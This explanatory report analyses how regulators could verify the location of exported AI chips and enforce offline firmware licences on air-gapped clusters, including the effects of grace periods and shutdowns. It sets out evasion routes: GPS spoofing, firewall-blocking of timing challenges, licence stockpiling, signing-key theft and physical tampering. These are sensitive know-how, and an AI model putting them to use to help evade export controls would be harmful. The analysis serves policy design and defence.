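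Such a site would no longer be air-gapped, though, and a host state that had forbidden outside connections would probably forbid this one too. Security staff would also have reason to object, because signatures look like random numbers and it would be difficult to confirm that nothing else was leaving with them. Any filter they put on the link would need to be fast, since holding each message for 5 milliseconds in each direction would add 1,000 kilometres to the limit.

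Alternatively, the verifier could install a landmark inside the building. This would be a sealed box that sends challenges over the cluster's internal network, times the replies and signs the results. A courier could then carry the measured delays out on a disk, because a device the verifier trusts would have timed the replies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that one of its secure devices could serve as a landmark, and notes that one very close to the chip could be very precise. For example, a reply after 0.1 milliseconds would put the chip within 10 kilometres of the box, though real replies may be slower because the chip needs time to sign them.

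But the verifier would then have to establish where the box was. If the operator moved it along with the servers, every measurement would still be correct. The arrangement still reduces the problem from locating 10,000 chips to locating one box, which an inspector could seal to the building and check at each visit. However, anyone who extracted the key from the box could sign false delays for the entire cluster.

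### Satellite signals and neighbouring chips

Satellite positioning could locate the box, or the chips themselves, without sending anything out. IAPS puts its accuracy at 3 to 100 metres under good conditions, far better than any delay-based method. But satellite signals often don't reach inside a data centre, so the site would need an outdoor antenna, and the operator would control that antenna and its cable.

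The more serious weakness is that satellite signals are easy to counterfeit, for as little as $200 according to IAPS. ICWA's *Is GPS leading us in the wrong direction?*, a review of Katherine Dunn's book *Little Blue Dot*, explains that civilian signals are unencrypted, so anyone with enough technical knowledge can imitate them. The review also cites a 2024 industry estimate that interference affects some 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of military activity near conflict zones. A cluster near such a zone could therefore report a false position even if its operator is honest.

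Jamming drowns out the real signals and leaves an obvious gap in the record, while a counterfeit signal leaves a normal-looking record with the wrong location. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026) describes a portable detector from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can distinguish false signals from real ones even when both are equally strong. It is meant for hauliers who want to know whether someone is deceiving them. In an export check, the operator of the building housing the detector might be the one doing the deceiving, so the verifier would have to secure the detector as well as the receiver.

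Another option is to check whether the chips are still together, without finding their absolute location. Chips in a cluster already communicate constantly, and they could regularly confirm that their neighbours are present. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes one proponent as saying, "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together." These checks work behind an air gap because they use only the internal network. A courier could carry the results to the verifier if the chips signed them.

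Neighbour checks would make it harder to take a few chips from a large cluster unnoticed. If someone removed 40 of the 10,000, their neighbours would record the absence, and the operator would have to explain it as a repair or a loss. The checks would not detect a move of the whole cluster, because each chip would have the same neighbours at the new site. The smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China could have passed a neighbour check by keeping them together. Adding a sealed landmark would strengthen the checks, because an operator who moved the cluster would have to move or deceive the landmark too.

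### What a verifier can infer from silence

If the operator built the example cluster without an outside connection and declared this from the start, the verifier cannot infer anything about the chips' location from their silence. It has never had a delay measurement for these chips, and its timing record would stay blank even if they left the building a week after delivery. The verifier has to use another method to learn where they are.

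If the cluster was connected until the host state ordered it offline, the verifier still has the earlier measurements. Suppose the last replies arrived on 1 June and took 8 milliseconds. They show that the chips were within 800 kilometres of the landmark that day, but an aircraft could have taken some of them to another continent by 3 June. The way the chips stop replying may help explain why they stopped. If all 10,000 stop in the same minute, a cut connection is the likely cause. If 40 stop over a month while the rest keep replying, removal or failure is more likely. This pattern isn't proof, because an operator could disconnect the whole site to hide the removal of a few chips.

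Chips sent to an undisclosed site may never have answered a delay check. To the verifier, they look the same as chips still in a warehouse, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods* acknowledges that delay checks offer limited visibility during shipping and storage. The verifier needs to know when each chip should have started answering to notice that one is missing, which is one reason to keep a registry. If a diverted chip did answer, a fast reply to a landmark near its real location could expose it, but an operator hiding the chip's location would probably block or slow the reply.

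IAPS counts chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among those a regulator might find suspicious. A failure to report is stronger evidence of diversion when it is rare among lawful operators. Suppose 95 per cent of diverted chips and 5 per cent of lawful chips do not report. A chip that does not report is then 19 times as likely to come from the diverted group as from an equally large lawful group. If half of all lawful chips are offline for good reasons, the ratio falls to 1.9, and a failure to report is only weak evidence of diversion. A verifier can partly address this problem by asking lawful operators to declare isolated sites in advance and checking those sites in another way.

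### Whether smugglers would stay offline

Critics claim that smugglers would keep their chips offline, so the check would inconvenience only honest customers. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues more generally that the proposed tracking does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

Supporters reply that a large commercial site needs network connections to make money. A company that rents chips to remote customers cannot serve them from behind an air gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes ping-based checks as a low-cost deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

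Some evidence suggests that restricted chips do go online. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips through monitoring pages left open on the internet, at network addresses that appeared to be in China. They included 32 B300s, a recent model subject to strict US export licensing. Lava cautioned that the traffic may pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its finding did not establish any export violation. The search could find only machines that were online, so it does not indicate how many smuggled chips are offline.

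The supporters' reply is weaker than it appears, because an operator can let customers in and still block the landmark's challenges at the firewall. Some buyers also don't need remote customers. A military laboratory that trains its own models could load its data from disks and stay isolated for years.

The critics' claim is also incomplete, because a diverted chip that goes offline still appears in a registry of chips that are supposed to respond. It is listed as unresponsive, along with chips at lawful operators' isolated sites, which may make up most of the list. The verifier then needs another way to tell them apart, such as on-site audits, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the Chip Security Act, recommends for air-gapped data centres.

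## Licences a chip needs in order to run

Timing checks cannot locate the chips in an isolated cluster, but a government could still limit how long those chips keep working. Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, a small file signed by a regulator or another issuer. If the issuer learns that the chip was smuggled, it can refuse the next licence, and the chip stops when the current one expires. This licence is separate from the export licence that permits the original sale.

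### How the firmware design works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence is for one chip, has its own serial number, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

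The process has five steps:

1. **Request.** A chip with no usable licence returns an error message and refuses to compute. The operator collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator. For air-gapped chips, Petrie suggests an email or a web portal, which the operator can use from a computer elsewhere.
2. **Signature.** If the regulator approves, it signs licences for each chip with its private key. The chipmaker could distribute them, but Petrie would leave the decision to someone else, since refusing customers is bad publicity for a chipmaker.
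3. **Check.** The firmware confirms that the licence is for this chip, that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
4. **Record.** The chip stores the serial number, so that the same licence won't work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. **Halt.** The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

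The design relies on three hardware features. With firmware verification, the chip will not start if its firmware lacks the chipmaker's signature, so an operator cannot load a copy with the licence check removed. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only go up, which stops the operator from going back to firmware that the chipmaker signed before the check existed. Secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and is hard for the operator to rewrite, holds the chip's identity and the record of used licences.

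Nvidia's public description of the H100 mentions firmware verification and rollback protection. Since rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum version number, Petrie infers that the H100 has all three features. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. The memory may consist of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never reset, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds might be unused. If each licence burned one fuse, 50 spare fuses would last less than a year with weekly licences but more than 12 years with 90-day licences.

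Long licences have a drawback, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. To keep the remainder, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the operator could not. An operator who shut down an eight-chip server for repairs on day 3 of a 90-day licence would lose 87 days on each chip and would need spare licences on site to restart them.

Petrie acknowledges that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware. Such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but the paper reports no test of this.

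### What "offline" means

The chip can check a licence without contacting anyone, because the regulator's public key is already in its firmware and the licence can arrive on a disk. But each renewal needs a new signature from the issuer, which the operator cannot produce. If the issuer stops signing, even an air-gapped cluster will stop running once its current licences expire.

An expiring licence also removes the need for a remote "off" signal, because the chip stops unless someone renews the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's later hardware design, points out that nobody can reliably send such a signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

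Schemes that need a live server don't work on an isolated cluster. One example is region locking, an IAPS idea that Ansari describes, in which a chip loses functions if it cannot verify its location. If verification relies on timed replies, an isolated chip can never pass.

The hardware design in *Embedded Off-Switches* requires the chip to send out new random numbers, one from each of its security circuits, before every licence, but this exchange can be slow. The paper suggests carrying these messages on storage devices as an emergency measure when a network fails, but an air-gapped site would do this routinely. The random numbers total about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, so the example cluster would send out about 100 megabytes per renewal. The paper acknowledges that this may worry air-gapped sites, since the numbers could conceal other data.

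The slow exchange matters most after a power cut, because each circuit's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, and the chip cannot do anything until it gets a new licence. If power failed at the example cluster, all 10,000 chips would stay idle until a courier had taken their numbers out and brought licences back, which would take a week on the timetable for attestation by courier.

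| | Licence issued in advance | Licence issued on request | Live check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the gap | Chip identities out once, then licences in | Random numbers out and licences in, every time | Timed messages in both directions |
| Works by courier | Yes | Yes, with one round trip per renewal | No |
| Restart after a power cut | Immediate, with a spare licence on site | After a courier round | Not possible while isolated |
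| Operator can store spare licences | Yes | No | No |

*Embedded Off-Switches* includes a variant that replaces the random number with the circuit's identity and a running count of licences used. An issuer who tracked the count could presumably sign the next licence without receiving anything from the site. That would suit a site that lets no data out, but the operator could then stockpile licences again.

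### Limits by date and limits by use

A licence can expire on a set date or after a set amount of use. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count, including energy, arithmetic operations and data transferred to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time.

A licence that expires on a set date needs a clock that the operator cannot adjust. Computers normally get the time over a network, but behind an air gap the operator controls any time server. The issuer could put a signed date on the same disk as the licences, and the chip could reject any date earlier than the latest one it had received. But a signed date shows only that the present is no earlier than that date, so the chip cannot use it to detect that a licence has expired since the disk left the issuer.

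The chip would therefore need its own protected clock, though not a very accurate one. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than three minutes in 90 days, which would ruin a distance measurement but makes no difference to a licence. Continuous power is harder to provide. The clock has to keep running while the chip is in a shipping crate or a switched-off server, so it needs a battery, which the designers also have to protect. If the battery dies, the chip can no longer determine whether its licence has expired.

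A use limit needs no clock, because the chip only has to count its own activity. But the issuer has less control over when that activity happens. A chip switched on half the time could spread a 90-day allowance over 180 days if it never lost power unexpectedly and had memory to save the remainder. Even in Petrie's simpler design, a licence stored on a disk remains valid for years if the chip has not yet loaded it.

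An issuer needs a date limit to stop chips from running after a certain date, but a use limit is better for capping total computation. A licence could include both and expire when it reaches either limit. If the clock failed, the use limit would still apply.

### How much computing a refusal leaves

When an issuer refuses to renew, the chips can still use the licences they already have. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example cluster have 90-day licences with evenly staggered expiry dates. On the day of the refusal, some chips have almost no time left and others have nearly 90 days, with an average of 45. The cluster can therefore still do 10,000 × 45 = 450,000 chip-days of work. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total is:

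450,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

By comparison, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari explains. An operator who had just lost its licences could in theory still train a model above that threshold, but the cluster would shrink during the run, with only half the chips still working after 45 days. However, three quarters of the remaining chip-days fall within those first 45 days, so an operator who expected a refusal could get most of the work done early.

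If all the licences expired on the same day instead, a refusal to renew just before that day would leave the cluster almost no licensed running time, and a refusal just after a renewal would leave it 900,000 chip-days. Staggering the expiry dates makes the remaining time predictable and halves the maximum, but the issuer can no longer time a refusal to stop the whole cluster at once.

The remaining work is proportional to the length of the licence:

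| Licence length | Average chip-days left | Operations left | Last chip stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1 day |
| 7 days | 35,000 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 150,000 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 30 days |
| 90 days | 450,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 90 days |
| 365 days | 1,825,000 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 365 days |

The figures in the last column are for chips that run continuously. Keeping the average at or below 10^25 operations would limit licences for this cluster to about 58 days.

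An air gap limits how far an issuer can go in this direction. If a courier visits every 28 days, each visit has to bring at least 28 days of permission for every chip, or the cluster will stop before the next visit. The issuer could divide this into four weekly licences, but all four would be on site from the day of delivery. If the issuer also allowed a 14-day reserve in case the courier was late, the cluster would have between 140,000 and 420,000 chip-days of permission left at any time, with an average of 280,000. That average allows about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about eight times the 1.2 × 10^24 in the table for weekly licences.

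Short licences would still be useful at such a site, because a chip that lost power would forfeit at most a week of its allowance, but they would use up the chip's fuses faster.

### Stockpiled licences

If every chip in the example cluster also had one spare 90-day licence, the cluster could run for another 1.35 million chip-days (about 4.7 × 10^25 operations) after the issuer refused new licences, instead of 450,000. With four spares per chip, about a year's supply, it could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the issuer would have little power to stop it in an emergency.

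Petrie recommends storing several licences in the chip's memory to avoid interruptions, and an honest operator who depends on couriers has good reason to keep spares in case a delivery is late or the power fails. But the issuer cannot withdraw a licence once it is inside an air-gapped site, because the operator decides which disks enter.

Petrie's remedy is to require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before the issuer provides more. For an isolated cluster, a courier could deliver signed records to the issuer showing the last licence serial number each chip had used. If the issuer sent a new licence only after the chip had started the previous one, no chip would have more than the rest of its current licence and one spare.

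A site that lets nothing out could not provide those records. The issuer could instead send licences on a fixed schedule, such as 90 days' allowance every 90 days. That works well if the chips run all the time, but if they run only half the time, the operator accumulates about 180 days of unused allowance per chip each year, or 1.8 million chip-days across the cluster. Expiry dates on the licences would prevent this, but only if the chips had trustworthy clocks.

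An operator cannot stockpile licences that are issued on request, because each one is tied to a number the chip has just generated. Allowance could still build up inside the chip if the issuer approved it faster than the chip used it, so the issuer has to keep count of what it has approved.

### The CNAS and RAND proposals

In January 2024, CNAS proposed "operating licenses" for data-centre chips and compared them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew each licence periodically, and could withhold renewal if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or the user refused a legally required check. CNAS's other condition was up-to-date firmware, which the security module would struggle to enforce behind an air gap because it has no way to detect that a newer version exists. The issuer could perhaps solve this by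 including a minimum firmware version in each licence.

CNAS saw firmware licences as a first stage, for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. The next stage would be tamper-evident hardware, which shows permanent signs of interference and so suits sites that inspectors can visit. Later generations of hardware would aim to resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to achieve adequate hardware security.

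RAND, an American research organisation, also published a licensing proposal in 2024. According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's version drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires, instead of stopping. The example cluster would then have the computing power of 100 licensed chips, which is still about 1.3 × 10^24 operations per year. This might let staff test equipment and diagnose faults while they wait for a renewal. The choice between slowing a chip and stopping it is separate from how the chip checks its licence.

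RAND's other proposal, the Fixed Set, needs no renewal. It would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a specified group of chips, and at a much lower speed with any others. An air gap would not affect this restriction, because it applies to traffic inside the building. If someone sold 40 chips from the example cluster, the buyer could not connect them at full speed to chips from other sources.

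The size of the group determines how useful the restriction is. Large training runs need fast connections between servers, so the operator of the example cluster might reasonably ask for all 10,000 chips to be in one group. But then the restriction would not affect someone who moved the entire cluster. Broken chips also need replacing, and O'Gara and colleagues list a secure way to admit replacements as an open research question. Ansari rates chip-level restrictions of this kind as speculative and notes that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A limit on connection speed becomes less restrictive as training methods need less communication.

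Chipmakers would need a reason to build any of this. CNAS (2024) later recommended that the Commerce Department define security features that would exempt exported hardware from new restrictions. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* sets out one such exemption. The number of advanced chips that a firm in certain countries could receive each year without an export licence would fall from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to 200, but the higher limit would still apply to chips with approved features, such as renewable offline licences. The example cluster is far above both limits, so its operator would need an ordinary export licence either way.

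### Chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are already in use without any licence check. Petrie's firmware design could in principle cover them, because manufacturers could send the update to chips they have already sold. Where a government could not compel owners to install the update, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future chip purchases.

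An owner who never plans to buy from the manufacturer again, or who has a smuggled chip with no warranty, would have little reason to install the new firmware. Rollback protection does not help, because it takes effect only after someone installs the update and raises the minimum version number. On an isolated cluster, signed evidence carried out by a courier could show which chips had the update, so a refusal would at least be visible.

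Installing the update once may not be enough. If someone finds a flaw in a signed release, the chipmaker can fix it only in chips whose owners accept the next version. Chips that never move past the flawed release remain vulnerable.

The problem would shrink as more chips were made. *Embedded Off-Switches* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had the feature, older chips would account for half of total computing power after 10 months and less than 4% after four years. But 10,000 older chips could still do as much work as before. The feature would therefore be more useful for keeping diverted chips out of the largest future clusters than for controlling clusters that already exist.

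### Theft of the issuer's signing key

A chip in these designs needs only the issuer's public key to check a licence, so taking the chip apart would not help anyone forge one. The issuer keeps the secret key, and anyone who stole it could sign unlimited licences for every chip that accepts its signatures.

Recovery would be especially hard on an isolated cluster. In the firmware design, the issuer could replace the public key with an update, but an operator using forged licences would not install it. In the *Embedded Off-Switches* design, the public key is part of the silicon, so nobody can replace it.

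Both designs therefore try to make key theft harder and limit its effects. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for instance two thirds of an approved group, so one stolen key would not be enough. The hardware design adds separate keys for different batches of chips. If ten keys each covered 1,000 chips in the example cluster, stealing one would unlock only a tenth of them.

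Losing the keys would be as serious as having them stolen, because no chip could receive another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup must also be guarded. In the firmware design, the chipmaker's own key is also a risk. Anyone who obtained it could sign firmware that has no licence check, and then it would not matter how many regulators had to approve a licence. Petrie notes that an employee of the chipmaker could do the same damage by inserting a hidden weakness.

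### Physical tampering

The operator of an isolated cluster can work on the chips in private for as long as it likes. In the firmware design, it could tamper with parts such as the meter, the record of used licences and the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie suggests taking several measurements of use and cancelling the remaining allowance if they don't match. That would make tampering harder, but an honest operator with a faulty sensor could lose weeks of permission to run the chip.

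These defences can be useful against smuggling even if they are imperfect. Burga's draft rule would require features whose removal would take time or money in proportion to the number of chips. An attack that takes a skilled technician a day per chip might be worthwhile for one chip, but would take 10,000 technician-days for the example cluster. A software attack that worked on every chip at once would be far more damaging.

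*Embedded Off-Switches* applies the same reasoning within each chip, since an attacker would have to defeat most of its thousands of security circuits without breaking the functions they control. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. The main adversary in its threat model is a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, the size of the example cluster. It treats a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious threat. Other designs would put enforcement in a separate guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure.

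O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips in such attacks are also becoming cheaper. Burga concludes that no current or proposed mechanism would make it safe to export advanced chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around any of them. For a lawful operator in a third country, tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections may be enough. An inspector visiting an air-gapped site could also deliver the next licences.

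### What exists in 2026

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that in the best case chips could have it within a year. Ansari's April 2026 review still classes hardware off-switches and licensing strong enough to resist hostile owners as "requires R&D", meaning that the technology is plausible but has no working prototypes. The review rates licensing that builds on the attestation features already in commercial chips as near-term. The designs in both of Petrie's papers remain proposals, and neither paper reports a trial on a real AI chip.

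Some parts of a licensing system are in everyday use. Many computers check the signature on their firmware before starting. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, which Petrie considers harder than licensing because the cards had to distinguish one kind of work from another. The closest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. But Intel designed it to sell features to willing customers, who have much less reason to attack it than a smuggler with 10,000 disabled chips.

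## What a chip does when contact stops

Petrie's firmware design stops a chip that runs out of licences, while a server running Fleet Intelligence keeps computing when it can't send reports. Several options lie between them. Designers have to choose the rule before the chip is sold, because once a host state has cut a cluster off, nobody outside can change the rule without the operator's help.

### Five responses to a missed check

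A missed check produces no result, while a failed check produces a wrong reply, for instance because the firmware doesn't match Nvidia's reference values. A failed check is evidence that something has changed, so it could reasonably have a harsher consequence than a missed one. A missed check may come from a cut cable, a late courier or a smuggler, and nothing inside the chip can distinguish these causes.

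A design can respond to a missed check in five ways:

1. Carry on silently. The chip works at full speed, and nobody outside learns that the check did not happen.
2. Carry on and alert the verifier. The chip works at full speed, but the verifier finds out. An isolated chip cannot send an alarm, so the verifier needs its own timer that goes off when an expected message does not arrive.
3. Carry on for a grace period. The chip works at full speed for a set time, then slows down or stops.
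4. Run at reduced performance. The chip does much less work per second until a check succeeds.
5. Stop. The chip does no work until a check succeeds.

A chip fails open if it keeps running indefinitely, whether or not anyone raises an alarm, and fails closed if it slows down or stops. Designers can combine responses, for example alerting the verifier on the first day, letting the chips run for a month and then slowing them. An offline licence already works like a grace period, because a chip can use up its remaining allowance after the issuer refuses a renewal.

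### Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already sells software that slows down when it loses contact with a licence server. Its virtual GPU software divides a physical chip among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one server. Each virtual machine requests a licence when it starts, holds it while it runs and returns it when it shuts down. Nvidia's *Licensing* sets out what happens when a licence is missing:

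| Situation | Time at full performance | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Machine starts without a licence | 20 minutes | Computing falls to an "idle level" |
| Licensed machine loses Nvidia's cloud licence server | 7 days by default | Performance degrades |
| Licensed machine loses a local licence server | Configurable | Performance degrades |

Full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid licence.

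Nvidia has restricted unlicensed use of its graphics products in stages. According to its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for an older release, an unlicensed machine can display at most 15 frames per second after 20 minutes, and its general computing slows down. After 24 hours, the limit drops to 3 frames per second and general computing stops working.

An isolated site can run its own licence server, which Nvidia's *Integrating License Services* describes as ideal for air-gapped environments. Staff download licence files from an online portal and upload them to the local server by hand. According to Nvidia's user guide for the licence system, the files are valid for three years from the download. A site can connect as many as nine local servers, so its machines can still get licences if one server fails.

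If the example cluster relied on the cloud server, its virtual machines would start to slow down seven days after the host state cut the link. With a local server, they would keep renewing their licences over the internal network, so the cut would not affect them until the licence file expired, up to three years later.

This is an imperfect model for export control, because the restriction is in software rather than in the silicon and is meant to make customers pay. For some uses, Nvidia enforces the licence only through the contract. The standard status command then reports that the product is licensed even though no machine has obtained a licence, so a verifier could not treat that report as evidence. But the example shows that a chipmaker can sell computing that degrades when contact ends and recovers at once when contact resumes. Other vendors also allow grace periods of several weeks.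 GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* explains how customers can set a licence from a local server to last between 7 and 54 days, with a default of 21.

### The example cluster after the link is cut

Suppose the host state cuts the example cluster's link at the start of day 1. All 10,000 chips are running at full load, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and nobody tampers with them. The grace period lasts 30 days, after which the chips stop. Under reduced performance, the chips run at 1% of normal, the level in RAND's licensing proposal, from the first missed check. The table shows how many operations the cluster could have completed by the end of each day.

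| Response | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on silently | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Carry on and alert the verifier | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 30-day grace period | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Reduced performance | 3.5 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
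| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On day 1, a verifier with a timer knows that all 10,000 chips stopped reporting at the same time, which suggests that the link was cut. Without a timer, the verifier may not know anything is wrong until somebody happens to check the records. If the chips stop at once, the operator loses every job in progress. If they slow to 1% instead, the operator can perhaps still save its work. A grace period gives the operator a month to arrange a courier.

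By day 30, a verifier who was alerted has had time to telephone the operator, read the government's order and ask for a visit. A refusal by the host state would also be useful information. If the chips kept running without alerting anyone, there may have been no inquiry at all. Any cluster still running at full speed has by then passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, so a 30-day grace period is long enough for it to train a model above that threshold.

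By day 90, chips with a grace period have been idle for 60 days, and the operator has lost 600,000 chip-days of work. The verifier's location evidence is 90 days old under all five responses, because stopping a chip does not reveal where it is. The verifier can conclude only that, if nobody has defeated the mechanism, the chips are idle. It cannot observe whether they are, because a chip behind an air gap sends it no data whether idle or working.

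After a year, a cluster that failed open could have performed about 12 times as much computation as the EU threshold, while one running at 1% of full speed could have performed about an eighth of the threshold amount. If the verifier is alerted to the disconnection, it can list the 10,000 chips as unaccounted for and refuse to approve further sales to the operator. Without an alert, it might first learn of the disconnection from a journalist.

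If the host state then lifted its order, chips that had kept running could respond to a location check within minutes. The verifier would learn where they were that day, but not where they had been or what they had computed during the year. Chips that had stopped would first need new permission to run, which could arrive over the restored link.

### False alarms and grace periods

The figures in this example are illustrative. A verifier monitors 1,000 connected sites. In one year, 5 of them commit a violation, such as selling chips to a forbidden buyer, and each violation causes one long silence. Ordinary faults cause another 2,000 long outages, an average of two per site. The share of silences that come from violations is:

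5 / (5 + 2,000) ≈ 0.25%

If chips stopped at every long silence, they would interrupt lawful work 400 times for each violation they caught.

A chip can miss a check for mundane reasons. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes a licence request that fails when the clocks on the two machines differ by more than 10 minutes, commonly because one missed a daylight-saving change. Such an error could affect many sites on the same weekend.

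If the chips have a grace period long enough for 1,980 of the 2,000 outages to end, only 20 outages and the 5 violations are left. A silence that outlasts the grace period then has a 5 / 25 = 20% chance of coming from a violation. That is about 80 times the chance without a grace period, and the change requires no new technology.

The verifier can improve on this by asking why contact stopped. If phone calls and documents explained 18 of the remaining 20 outages, 5 of the 7 unexplained silences would be violations, or 71%. The main advantage of alerting the verifier at the start of the grace period, rather than at the end, is that it leaves time for these inquiries.

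Waiting longer has diminishing returns, though. For 90% of silences to be violations, fewer than one lawful outage per year could remain across all 1,000 sites. Outages that last for months probably have causes that more waiting won't remove, such as a government order. Violators can also plan around a known grace period. If 2 of the 5 finished and reconnected in time, the share of silences that are violations would fall from 20% to 3 in 23, or 13%.

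### When stopping makes sense

Let p be the chance that a silence comes from a violation. If it does, stopping the chips prevents some amount of harm, H. If it doesn't, stopping them costs a lawful operator some loss, L. The average benefit of stopping is p × H and the average cost is (1 − p) × L, so stopping is justified only if:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

Dividing both sides by p × L gives H / L > (1 − p) / p, so the harm prevented must be more than (1 − p) / p times the lawful operator's loss.

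If each of the example cluster's 10,000 chips earns $2 per hour, a mistaken stop lasting 30 days loses 10,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $14.4 million. The hourly price is illustrative, like the probabilities.

| Chance that the silence is a violation | Required ratio of harm to loss | Harm that stopping must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (no grace period) | 400 | $5.8 billion |
| 20% (after the grace period) | 4 | $58 million |
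| 71% (after asking questions) | 0.4 | $5.8 million |

A government that feared a catastrophe might accept the first row, but it is hard to justify for ordinary smuggling. Rental income also understates L if other people depend on the operator's services.

H includes only harm that stopping would prevent. If half of all violators could defeat the mechanism, H would be half as large and the required p would rise. A grace period raises p but also lowers H, because harm that occurs before the stop doesn't count. If the harm builds up evenly over a year, a 30-day grace period lowers H by only about 8% while raising p from 0.25% to 20%. If the harm comes from a single training run that takes 25 days, the same grace period reduces H to zero. Much of the disagreement about grace periods therefore depends on how quickly a diverted cluster could do serious damage.

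If harm and loss are both proportional to computing power, slowing the chips to 1% of full speed doesn't change the calculation much, because it would prevent 99% of the harm and impose 99% of the loss. Slowing them is better than stopping them only if a small amount of computing is much more useful to lawful operators than to violators. That may often be true, since the equivalent of 100 chips could keep a modest service running but would add little to a large training run.

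The rule also applies to each loss of contact separately, so the inequality leaves out the effects of a well-known policy of stopping chips. Such a policy might deter some violations and might also drive some lawful buyers to other suppliers.

### A site that is always offline

Silence carries no information at a site that is always offline. A lawful isolated site never answers a network check, and neither does an unlawful one. By Bayes' rule, the verifier should multiply its earlier odds of a violation by this ratio:

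chance of silence if unlawful / chance of silence if lawful = 1 / 1 = 1

The odds therefore stay the same. If 5 of 1,000 isolated sites are violators, the chance that any one of them is a violator is 0.5% on day 1 and still 0.5% on day 365. (It was 0.25% in the earlier example because that figure counted outages, and the connected sites averaged two each.)

A grace period would not help, because there are no short outages to filter out. If it counted down from the last network contact, all 1,000 sites would stop when it ended, including 995 lawful ones.

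The verifier needs some other event that lawful sites usually complete and violators often miss, which could be a scheduled courier visit. If all 5 violators and 20 lawful sites missed a visit, 20% of the sites that missed one would be violators, as in the connected case. The chips' countdown would have to restart when the courier delivered a new licence or challenge, and if visits took place every 28 days, it would have to run for more than 28 days.

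### The case for failing open

The most immediate argument against failing closed is safety. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if AI runs essential services, a successful attack on its computing infrastructure could cause significant harm and disruption. A mistaken shutdown could do the same. Supporters of failing closed can reply that such services should have a backup anyway, because chips and power supplies break. Nvidia states in a legal notice in its licensing FAQ that its products are not designed for life-support equipment or for uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to injure someone. The reply is incomplete because a backup that uses the same kind of chips in the same building would lose contact and stop at the same time as the main system.

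Another argument for leaving out an off-switch is that attackers could take control of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the software for ping-based checks could not alter a chip's performance, even if someone moved the chip, and the Chip Security Act itself would not require a kill switch. In a fail-closed design, an attacker who cannot forge a licence can still block one by cutting links, delaying couriers or disabling the issuer. A single attack on the issuer could eventually idle every cluster it serves.

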